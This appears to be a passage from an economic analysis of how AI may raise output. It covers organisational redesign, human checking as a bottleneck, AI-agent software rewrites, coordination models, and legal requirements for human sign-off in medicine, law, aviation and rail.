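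Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb make a similar case in their 2022 book *Power and Prediction*. They distinguish point solutions, which improve one step without changing the others, from system solutions, which are useful only if other steps change too. For example, a fashion shop with better sales forecasts gains little if it still orders stock once a season. To benefit fully, it needs suppliers who can deliver every week.

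Evidence from the computer era supports the same conclusion but is weaker than the historical story. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) cites a 2002 study by Bresnahan and others in which firms gained more from information technology if they also reorganised. Farach notes that this does not show that reorganising matters more than the direct effect on tasks. The systems argument is also hard to quantify, because nobody can list the tasks of a system that has not been designed yet.

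### How redesign removes a bottleneck

The law firm in the first section could complete only 100 contracts a week because it had 100 hours for review and each contract needed a full hour. The firm could reduce the need for review in several ways. It could skip review for small deals by using standard terms that both sides accept in advance. It could have clients supply the facts on a form instead of in a long email. Or it could replace much of the checking with software that compares each draft with approved clauses and passes only the differences to a lawyer.

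If these changes cut review to six minutes for 80 percent of contracts and leave the rest at an hour, the average review time falls to 0.28 hours. The same lawyers can then complete 357 contracts a week. σ is still 0, because the redesign reduces the review that the average contract needs without making drafting a better substitute for review.

A forecaster can model redesign as a productivity gain in the remaining tasks. Needing a fifth less of that work per unit of output is equivalent to the earlier 25 percent gain, which raised the limit for free cognitive work from 1.19 to 1.49. A moderate saving on the bottlenecks therefore raises output more than an unlimited supply of everything else. It is also harder to achieve, because many of these bottlenecks are in physical work such as nursing or building.

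### Checking as the new bottleneck

Redesigning production around AI can also create a bottleneck in checking its output. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that AI output in law, medicine or engineering is only a draft, because someone is accountable for the result and has to check it. Unlike a spreadsheet, which does arithmetic reliably, AI can make mistakes that look plausible. The net gain is the time saved on the draft minus the time spent checking it. In April 2026 a leading Wall Street law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, had to answer for a court filing with invented citations, which the opposing lawyers had found. Frey also warns that firms that hire fewer junior lawyers and analysts will end up with fewer people able to check AI's work.

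Farach models a related limit on managers. Each team member takes up some of the manager's time, partly for routine coordination, which AI can reduce, and partly for decisions that only a person can make. If each member takes 10 percent of the manager's time, the manager can lead ten people. If 2 of those 10 percentage points go to decisions that AI cannot take over, the team can never grow beyond 50 people. A similar limit might apply to someone who supervises AI agents, though Farach assumes how much time the human decisions take and has not measured it.

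The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much checking matters to the whole economy. Suppose AI does all cognitive work, which accounts for a third of costs, and the people who used to do it now check it. If checking takes a quarter as long as doing the work did, they can approve four times as much. The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level, assuming nobody moves to other work.

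| σ | No checking needed | Checking takes a quarter of the time | Checking takes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.18 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| 0.75 | 3.4 | 1.48 | 1.24 |

Checking removes most of the gain when σ is high but hardly matters when σ is low, because the economy then soon has more cognitive work than it can use. Frey's argument is therefore strongest against forecasts that cognitive work alone will transform the economy.

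Its weak point is that it assumes people have to do the checking. Firms can reduce the number of checks by chaining AI steps together, as Demirer and colleagues describe, or have software do some of them. Where the law requires a person to approve something, neither change removes the need for that approval.

### Two software rewrites

Software is a good test, because programs can check much of the work. In May 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another made the corrections. They translated 535,496 lines in 11 days for about $165,000.

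Sumner estimates that the job would have taken three engineers a year, so the rewrite used roughly a hundredth of the engineers' time. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, though, it still cost about a fifth as much as doing it by hand. The estimate comes from an interested party, since Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner. Sumner says the team would never have done the rewrite by hand, so a list of its existing tasks would not have included it.

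Human checking did not slow the writing, because Bun already had an unusually thorough set of tests. One full run on Linux makes nearly 1.4 million checks. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, calls it crucial that the tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on both the old and the new version. Even so, at least 19 new faults got through, mostly in code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. Checking also took longer than writing. Eight weeks after Sumner accepted the new code, and after 11 rounds of security review, Bun had released it only as a preview, although Anthropic was already using it in its coding tool.

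GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent went more slowly. The job covered more than 800,000 lines and took about 14.5 weeks (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026). GitHub split it into 128 pull requests (batches of changes submitted for approval), used automatic tests and human reviewers, and kept releasing new versions throughout. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) objects to headlines that credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use but left out the reviewers, among others. GitHub's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026), says that a rewrite of this size was unaffordable before AI agents.

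Bun's rewrite produced about nine times as many lines per day as GitHub's. Human review probably explains part of the gap, but so does GitHub's choice to replace a working product piece by piece.

In both projects, the old program already defined what the new one should do, an advantage most software work lacks. Someone building a new product has to decide what customers want, and no test can settle that. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports that Ethan Mollick, a management professor, had a similar experience. AI systems acting as critics and fact-checkers found errors in his projects and proposed fixes, but did not judge whether the work was too long, repetitive or dull.

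Data from ordinary software teams fit Frey's argument better. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring such teams, reported on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily completed 98 percent more pull requests, but each review took 91 percent longer, and whole companies showed no clear gain. Frey cites a randomised trial in which experienced programmers were 19 percent slower with AI, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Both results are from 2025, before the models used in the two rewrites, so they are better evidence about adding AI to an unchanged process than about what newer models can do.

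### Competence and coordination

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, separate two ways in which AI can improve. Competence is skill at particular tasks. Coordination is the ability to work with others, and it determines how well a firm performs as it grows. In their main example, a firm with m workers, human or AI, produces this much per worker:

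L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1)

L is the firm's competence and y is its average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which soon levels off. When y is below 1, the last term shrinks as the firm grows, because people spend more time in meetings and information gets lost as it passes from person to person. Output per worker is highest when m equals 1.75/(1 − y) − 1.

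| Coordination (y) | Best firm size |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 16.5 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 0.999 | 1,749 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

The formula for the best firm size does not include competence, so an AI that passes the first threshold, by being better than every person at every task, makes each firm more productive but no larger. An AI that is more competent than every individual may still lose to a team. In the example, competence combines coding and writing with a σ of 0.5. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing and a writer with the opposite scores each have a competence of 1.8 alone, but together they reach 5. An AI that scores 4 at both tasks would be more competent than either person but would still lose to the pair if it coordinated no better and cost as much.

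The second threshold is a coordination of 1. Above it, a firm of AI agents produces more per agent as it grows, so in a very large market one firm ends up with nearly all the output. Imas and colleagues point out that regulation, competition between AI suppliers and capacity limits would probably prevent this in practice.

Jobs can disappear suddenly before AI reaches that threshold. In one of the paper's simulations, AI-only firms become cheaper than human-only firms when AI coordination reaches about 0.85, and all 12 human specialists lose their jobs at once. In another, people and AI work in the same firm, and the specialists' jobs disappear gradually as AI becomes more competent. The speed of job losses therefore depends partly on whether people and AI work in the same firms.

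Today's AI seems to be well below the second threshold. Imas and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that output grows with the number of agents raised to an exponent of 0.48 to 0.68, so ten times as many agents would produce only three to five times as much. The estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner, which is often the reason for using many agents. In Bun's rewrite, the copies of Claude were undoing one another's work within minutes of starting on the full set of files. They stopped after Sumner banned the commands responsible and divided the copies into four separate workspaces. This solution relied on a person to coordinate the agents and on a job that was easy to split up.

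The model assumes that AI has at least some skill at every task, so it does not show that good coordination can overcome every bottleneck. If AI could not do one essential task at all, a firm made up only of AI would have an L of zero and produce nothing, no matter how well its agents worked together.

### Can new firms skip the delay?

Electrification was slow partly because old factories still worked. A new firm has nothing to replace, so it can organise its work around AI from the start. OpenAI tried this with a software product that started without any existing code. In five months, three engineers directing its coding agent, Codex, produced about a million lines of code and completed roughly 1,500 pull requests, or 3.5 per engineer per day. These figures measure activity rather than the product's value to customers.

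Imas and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning, which finds that start-ups built around AI employ 25 percent fewer people than others founded at the same time and have fewer layers of management. If they produced as much as the others, their output per worker would be a third higher. That would be a large gain for a young firm, but far smaller than the hundredfold saving in engineers' time on Bun. Founders who choose to build around AI may differ from other founders in ways that affect how many people they hire.

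Most established firms have barely begun to redesign their work around AI. Krass, in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, cites a 2026 working paper in which eight in ten senior executives said AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity. But old software is one of the main obstacles to reorganising office work, and AI makes it much cheaper to rewrite. Factory owners in 1900 had no such advantage, because electricity did not make it cheaper to rebuild a factory. Jaloza (2026), in *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork*, describes how Microsoft moved another AI product to the programming language Rust while customers were using it. A 40-year delay like the one with electricity therefore seems unlikely for work done mainly on computers. Factories and hospitals will take longer, because they also have to replace buildings and equipment.

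New firms also need time to win customers. If firms built around AI produced 1 percent of national output, they would reach half of it in less than six years if their share doubled every year, but in about 17 years if it doubled every three. A ten-year forecast should therefore assume extensive redesign in software and some other office work, but only modest changes to today's tasks in most of the economy.

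## Human roles and approvals required by law

However a firm reorganises its work, it may still need a lawyer's signature, a second pilot or a regulator's permission. Rules like these keep some tasks with people, or make them take a fixed time, even if AI could do them better. Four kinds of rule matter most, and they limit output in different ways:

- **Reserved acts.** Only licence holders may do certain things, such as prescribing drugs. If they merely have to approve what AI has prepared, each of them can handle many more cases.
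- **Required presence or review.** A second pilot has to be there for the whole flight, however good the autopilot is.
- **Approvals that take time.** Clinical trials delay each new drug by years, but companies can test many drugs at once.
- **Contracts.** An employer may have promised its workers not to automate until a certain date.

### Reserved acts in medicine and law

US states decide who may practise medicine, and they are moving in opposite directions on AI. An Illinois law passed in August 2025 forbids AI from making therapeutic decisions by itself or conducting therapy with clients. Licensed therapists may use it for notes and scheduling, but they must review any treatment plan it drafts. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation.

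Utah has suspended some of its rules. The legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can adjust how a rule applies to a single AI product for a limited, supervised period, if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. In January 2026 the office announced a pilot with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), and the state promised not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic while the company keeps to the contract. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* reports that the state also made exceptions to other laws, including those on licensing and telehealth prescribing.

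The contract with the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) runs for 12 months and reduces doctors' review of the AI's prescription renewals in three phases. In phase one, a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, a doctor reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it. In phase three, doctors check only a random sample. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

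In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot. Officials refused the next day, pointing out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that doctors were still reviewing every decision and that the board is only advisory. The department's early progress report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, listed no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefits yet.

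In autumn 2026 Utah let another company, Nolla Health, issue first prescriptions for acne creams. Under the terms described in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample until the pilot ends in October 2027. Utah approved two other pilots at about the same time, for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that all three could end with AI providing care without human review.

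Federal law also does not allow AI to handle prescriptions, and a state cannot waive it. However, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilots therefore depend partly on the FDA's restraint, which a later administration could end without new legislation.

Lawyers have a similar monopoly, but its scope varies by country. In England, the Legal Services Act 2007 reserves a short list of activities, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people and firms. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield AI, a law firm that uses AI to help small businesses recover debts of up to £10,000. The client approves each step, the AI may not propose case law, and the firm's solicitors are responsible for everything the AI produces. England did not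 have to change its law because the licence belongs to a firm with human solicitors, not to the AI.

### Pilots, train crews, drivers and overseers

Under the US rule for airlines, "the minimum pilot crew is two pilots." This wording appears in the 2010 Code of Federal Regulations and was unchanged when CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal rules, last checked it in February 2026. The rule also bars one person from performing two required functions at the same time if each needs a certified crew member.

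Europe has considered letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other rests. Airbus and Dassault supported the idea, and AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase* gave 2027 as the earliest date. Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has since moved its decision to 2030. After a project that began in 2021, EASA concluded that it could not be sufficiently shown, with current cockpits, that one working pilot would be as safe as two. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA reached the same conclusion about flying with only one pilot on board.

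US freight trains normally need two people as well, an engineer who drives and a conductor who manages the rest of the train. A 2024 Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) rule requires this, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit upheld it on 11 August 2026 in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*. But small and medium-sized railroads can run one-person trains after notifying the FRA, as long as the trains carry no hazardous materials or the railroad was already running them that way. The largest railroads have to convince the FRA that one person would be "as safe or safer than" two.

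California allows driverless cars but can withdraw that permission for particular kinds of road. On 11 November 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of the cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo replied that the incidents at the construction site had involved no collisions or injuries. According to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, the company then stopped freeway rides in every other market too, and safety problems had already halted its California freeway rides once earlier in 2026.

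Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that a human overseer can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. It does not require a person to approve every decision, so one overseer may be able to watch thousands. The main exception is identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, where two competent people generally have to confirm each match before anyone acts on it. The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for most of the high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, in some cases until August 2028.

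### How much a sign-off limits output

Suppose a doctor handles 20 cases a day and spends 24 minutes on each. AI then takes over everything except a sign-off, which takes 5 percent of the old time, or 72 seconds. In the same eight hours, the doctor can sign off 400 cases. The gain per doctor therefore cannot exceed twenty times, no matter how good the AI becomes. More generally, the gain is

1/(f + (1 − f)·r)

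where f is the share of the old working time that the sign-off takes, and r is the fraction of the other work that the professional still does. When AI does all the other work, r is zero and the gain reaches its maximum of 1/f.

The legally required sign-off matters little while AI is still weak, but it matters more as AI improves. If AI halves the doctor's other work, the doctor can handle 1.9 times as many cases, compared with 2 times if there were no sign-off and AI halved all the work. If AI removes 90 percent of the other work, the doctor can handle 6.9 times as many cases, compared with 10 times without the sign-off.

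| What the person still has to do | Share of old working time | Highest gain per person |
|---|---|---|
| Sign off each case quickly | 5% | 20 times |
| Review each case thoroughly | 25% | 4 times |
| Handle the 28% of cases that AI passes on | 28% | 3.6 times |
| Be present throughout | 100% | none |

The 28 percent comes from the Doctronic pilot. In its first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. If the AI issued those renewals itself and doctors handled the rest, each doctor could handle at most 3.6 times as many requests. If the doctors also reviewed a tenth of the AI's renewals in full, the maximum would fall to 2.8 times. The true figure is probably lower, because the cases left to doctors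 tend to be the difficult ones. The sample was small, and the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic.

The hardest number to find is f. It should include all the time a conscientious reviewer needs, including the time to read the file. A doctor who signs off a case every 72 seconds all day is unlikely to catch many errors. The AI Act addresses this problem by requiring that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to trust a machine too much. If courts or insurers insist on a real review, f may be closer to 25 percent than to 5 percent. Some checks also require a person to be physically present. For example, a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but Doctronic's AI cannot (Drug Topics, 2026).

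When each professional can handle twenty times as many cases, only the professionals' share of the service's cost falls. If doctors account for 40 percent of a clinic's costs, cutting their time per case by 95 percent lowers the total cost per case by 38 percent.

The effect on national output is even smaller. The next table shows output as a multiple of its starting level, using Jones and Tonetti's example, in which cognitive work makes up a third of all costs and nobody changes jobs. Suppose the law requires a person for a fifth of that work, and AI does the rest in unlimited quantity. The fifth is only an illustration, roughly equal to the share of US workers who hold a government licence, though the law reserves only some of what they do.

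| σ | No legal limit | 5% sign-off | 25% review | People do all of the protected work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.49 | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| 0.75 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

A quick sign-off required by law, like the checking that firms choose to do, hardly lowers national output unless σ is high. If people have to do the protected work in full, the economy loses a quarter to a third of the total gain. For forecasts, the number of tasks that the law requires people to do in full therefore matters more than the number that need a human signature.

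### Drug trials and permits

A new drug must pass through several stages, and AI can speed up some of them far more than others. In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published typical industry durations for each stage, which total 13.5 years. Finding and refining a compound took 4.5 years, and laboratory and animal tests took another year. Phase I trials, which mainly test safety, took 1.5 years. Phase II trials, which look for signs that the drug works, took 2.5 years, as did the large phase III trials that confirm it. Another 1.5 years passed between the application for approval and the launch.

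The table shows how this total changes as one stage after another becomes faster. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Change | Years to launch | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5 | – |
| Discovery takes no time | 9.0 | 1.5 times |
| Laboratory and animal tests take no time | 8.0 | 1.7 times |
| The regulator decides ten months sooner | 7.2 | 1.9 times |
| Human trials take half as long | 3.9 | 3.4 times |

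Even with instant discovery, then, a new drug arrives only 1.5 times as fast. A forecast that runs to the end of 2036 should include only those AI-discovered drugs that companies find by the end of 2027. (How far AI can shorten discovery itself depends on laboratory work.)

Unlike a sign-off, a waiting period does not limit how much gets done in the long run. If AI supplied ten times as many equally good compounds, companies could eventually launch ten times as many drugs a year, provided they found enough patients and staff for the trials. Better compounds would help even without more trials. In Paul and colleagues' figures, the chances of success were 54 percent in phase I, 34 percent in phase II, 70 percent in phase III and 91 percent at the approval stage, so only about 12 percent of the compounds that enter human trials reach the market. Doubling that rate would double the number of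 new drugs, although each would take just as long.

Regulators can shorten some of the waiting. In June 2025 the FDA announced a scheme that aims to review selected drugs in one or two months instead of the usual ten to twelve, which is the basis for the ten months in the table. The trials take much longer than the review, and the law is only part of the reason. A company testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks has to wait until enough patients have had one. The first COVID-19 vaccines took less than a year, from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 to authorisation in December. Companies overlapped the trial phases and built production capacity before they had results, with governments bearing much of the financial risk. The virus was also spreading so fast that, among tens of thousands of volunteers, enough caught it within months to show whether the vaccines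 worked. A trial of a drug for a slow disease such as Alzheimer's would not have that advantage.

Approval to build can also take longer than the work AI might speed up. The White House Council on Environmental Quality found that US agencies took an average of 4.5 years to complete an environmental impact statement between 2010 and 2018. Suppose a power line needs one year of design, 4.5 years of environmental review and two years of construction, one after the other. AI that made the design instant would cut the total from 7.5 years to 6.5. In 2023 Congress set a two-year limit for these reviews. If agencies met it, the power line would take five years without AI.

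Agency staff spend part of this time studying the site, writing reports and answering objections, and AI could help them do this faster. The fixed part is often much shorter. For instance, a railroad that asks to run one-person trains normally gets an answer within 120 days, 60 of which are set aside for public comments. A forecaster should treat only those 60 days as fixed, and the rest as office work that AI could eventually shorten.

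### Port contracts

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts have stopped some automation through collective bargaining. After a three-day strike in October 2024, their union, the International Longshoremen's Association, won a contract that runs until 30 September 2030. The contract keeps an earlier ban on fully automated terminals and on equipment that works without human involvement. Employers may introduce partly automated cranes but must provide jobs alongside them.

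Such a contract is easier to include in a forecast than a law, because it has an end date and covers particular employers. The West Coast dockworkers' union accepted automation in its 2008 contract, and some terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach now use driverless equipment. Shipping companies could send more cargo to automated ports if those ports became much cheaper, but they have had little reason to do so yet. The consulting firm McKinsey found in 2018 that automated ports had lower operating costs but handled 7 to 15 percent less cargo for the same resources. The East Coast ban may therefore cost little at first, but it would cost more if AI made the machines as good as experienced crane operators before 2030.

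Automation may not follow when the clause expires, because the union can demand the same clause again. But the more money automation would save, the more the employers can afford to pay to have the clause removed.

### Do rules change when the gains are large?

People who expect fast change argue that legislators will rewrite these rules once they cost voters enough. The Baumol effect supports this argument because it makes protected tasks ever more expensive. But it also raises the incomes of the people the rules protect, which gives them more reason to defend the rules.

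Many rules have loosened. Large airliners carried a flight engineer as well as two pilots until a US presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two people could fly the new jets safely. American train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, and no federal rule on crew size prevented this. Utah announced its first prescription pilot program about 20 months after creating its AI office. Zach Boyd, the office's director, told Fierce Healthcare that changing the legal boundaries between professions is his department's core expertise.

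Most of the recent changes are smaller than they sound. After five months, Doctronic's AI still could not renew a prescription without a doctor's approval. Garfield AI handles only small debts, and its solicitors remain responsible. Regulators have shown in both cases that they will let AI do the work under supervision, but not yet that they will let it work unsupervised.

Other rules have become stricter while AI was improving. The court traces the train crew rule to July 2013, when oil tankers from a train with a one-person crew derailed and exploded in the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic, killing 47 people. The FRA proposed a two-person rule in 2016 but dropped it in 2019 because its accident data did not show that one-person trains were less safe. Another court threw out that decision in 2021, and the FRA issued the current rule in 2024. More than 98.5 percent of some 13,500 comments on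 it were favourable, many of them presumably from railroad workers and their supporters.

The railroads argued that the rule would force them to pay for workers they did not need. The judges gave this argument little weight, partly because the FRA might still approve one-person crews, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA's two-person rail crew rule* reports that one of the three judges wrote a 28-page dissent. The Biden administration issued the rule and the Trump administration defended it in court. BLET, the locomotive engineers' union, gave President Trump's officials full credit for that defense. Critics, including the National Taxpayers Union in *Eleventh Circuit Upholds "Full Crew" Railroad Regulation, 2-1*, still object that no substantial data show a need for the second person. The objection has some merit,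 since the FRA said much the same in 2019. The case is strong evidence that a costly rule can last without clear proof that it improves safety.

One reason is that the burden of proof usually falls on whoever wants to remove the person. If no serious error occurs in n cases, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. The 500 patients in the second stage of Nolla's pilot could therefore show, at best, that the AI causes serious harm in fewer than 0.6 percent of cases. That may be enough for acne cream but not for heart drugs. If airline flights with two pilots have one fatal accident in 5 million, showing that one pilot is as safe would take about 15 million flights without a fatal accident. Airlines cannot collect this evidence while the law forbids the flights, so regulators have to rely on simulators and judgement.

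Pilots like Utah's avoid this trap by letting the AI build a record while doctors still check its work. Driverless cars did the same with safety drivers on board. However, a good record does not protect a company from new restrictions. By Waymo's own analysis, which Fortune reported in November 2026, its cars had been in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The DMV still restricted the company because its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones, and it only had to amend one permit to do so.

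The gain also depends on the rule. If pilots account for a tenth of an airline's costs, flying with one pilot instead of two saves at most 5 percent of those costs, which is too little to overcome much public fear. The gain is larger in healthcare, because many patients wait a long time for a doctor or go without one. The reply is therefore most convincing for routine medical and legal decisions that people can get online, and least convincing for jobs where a single failure can kill hundreds of people.

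A reasonable starting assumption is that, once AI matches professionals, the first states or countries will take two to five years to replace full human review of low-risk decisions with spot checks, and ten years or more to relax crew rules for cockpits and the largest railroads. These estimates are judgements from a handful of cases, and one bad accident could double them.

When the timing is uncertain, it is better to calculate the outcome under each rule than to average the rules first. Suppose a forecaster thinks the law in ten years is equally likely to require a review that takes 25 percent of the old working time or a sign-off that takes 5 percent. The highest gain per professional would be 4 times under the first rule and 20 times under the second, for an average of 12. Averaging the two percentages first gives 15 percent and a highest gain of 6.7 times.

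## Whether AI will master the remaining tasks together

Even where the law does not require a person, a job may need one because AI cannot do some small part of it. More jobs will need a person if the tasks AI cannot do are spread across many jobs than if they are concentrated in a few. How long those jobs need one depends on whether AI masters those tasks at about the same time.

### Where the gaps fall

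Suppose every job consists of 20 tasks, and AI has a 95 percent chance of being able to do each one. If success at each task is independent of the others, AI can do all 20 tasks in 0.95²⁰ of jobs, or 36 percent. If success is perfectly correlated, AI can do either all of a job's tasks or none, so it can do every task in 95 percent of jobs. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure could be about 65 percent. AI can do 95 percent of all tasks in each case, so an exposure score would not show the difference.

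The effect on output depends on whether workers can change what they do. The table shows the limit on output, as a multiple of its starting level, in an economy that uses only labour. The 20 tasks take equal time, tasks within a job cannot replace one another, and σ between the output of different jobs is 0.5. AI does an unlimited amount of every task it can do.

| Where the gaps fall | Nobody changes tasks | Workers take on more of the remaining tasks in their own job | Workers can move to any job |
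|---|---|---|---|
| All in the same 5% of jobs | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| Scattered at random | 1.6 | 20 | 33 |

If the tasks AI cannot do are scattered across jobs, 64 percent of jobs still have work for a person, an average of 1.6 tasks each. If people keep spending only a twentieth of their time on each of those tasks, output rises by 56 percent. Once they spend all their time on them, output can rise 20-fold, as it would if the tasks fell in the same jobs. Scattering therefore limits output mostly in the first few years, before firms rearrange jobs. The difference in the last column matters less, because either figure would transform the economy.

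### Thousands of tasks rated by workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, provides the broadest evidence that AI's abilities rise together. It contrasts two patterns of progress. In a "crashing wave", AI goes from nearly always failing at a narrow set of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a "rising tide", it improves gradually at most tasks at once.

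Mertens and colleagues started with the O*NET tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10 percent of the time. GPT-5 wrote realistic examples of each task, including all the information needed to do it. Then 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered in up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 without being told that AI had written them. A score of 7 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. The March 2026 draft covered about 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings, and the July version covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

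In the July version, 60 percent of answers scored at least 7, and 27 percent were better than an average worker's. Success rates fell only slightly as tasks got longer. If the rate is 60 percent for one task, it is about 53 percent for a task that takes a person ten times as long. Success falls much faster with length in software tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Mertens and colleagues estimate the rate of decline from METR's data, and by that estimate the same tenfold increase in length would lower success from 60 to 34 percent.

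Newer models improved on short and long tasks by about the same amount, and they improved in nearly all groups of occupations. The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60 percent in mid-2024 to more than 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If that trend continues, success rates will reach 88 to 97 percent by 2030, depending on the length of the task. Mertens and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

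AI can improve at every task and still fail to complete most jobs. If a job has 20 tasks and failures are independent, an AI that succeeds at each task 88 percent of the time completes the whole job without a mistake only 8 percent of the time. At 97 percent, it does so 54 percent of the time. A firm can often fix an occasional failure by trying again, but a task that AI always fails is a bottleneck. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives an example of both from 2025, when GPT-5 attempted software tasks that take an expert between 1.5 and 3 hours. The model always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

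The MIT study provides little evidence about such tasks because its design excluded many of them. It left out work with little or no text, and GPT-5 checked that a language model could complete each example. No example required the AI to open files, use software or talk to people over several days. A week's work that fits into 700 words is also unusual, and a reader may not notice that a plausible plan would fail in practice. The flat curve itself is fairly convincing, because errors in workers' estimates of how long tasks take could explain it away only if the estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 5.5. So AI's written work seems to be improving evenly across occupations, and the newest models are probably already well above these success rates.

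### One general ability or many separate ones

Scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, also tend to rise together. Researchers summarise this with a general factor, a single number for each model that predicts its results on all the tests. Psychologists do the same with human intelligence tests.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard as of July 2026. Among the 96 model versions with scores on all 12, a single dimension explained 79 percent of the variation. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, including GDPval, which compares AI's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. These four did not form a separate group, and a simple average of a model's other scores predicted 77 percent of the variation in its scores on them. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that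 one factor explained 75 percent of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks, though its data came from the same leaderboard. In a separate collection of benchmarks, Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.68 between those from different categories, not far below the 0.79 within categories.

These correlations show that models improve on different tests at the same time, but not that they become good enough at the same time. If one score rises from 80 to 90 percent while another rises from 10 to 20, the two are perfectly correlated, but AI still fails most of the second test. Part of the correlation also arises because newer models are better at almost everything. When Zhu removed the trend over time, the general factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common fell from 75 to 60 percent, although the sample was too small to be sure that it fell at all. Individual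 pairs of tests can be nearly unrelated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.04 between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge, though it used a much smaller set of models.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two possible reasons for a general factor in benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together only because developers work on all of them at once to please their customers. Benchmark results would look much the same in either case.

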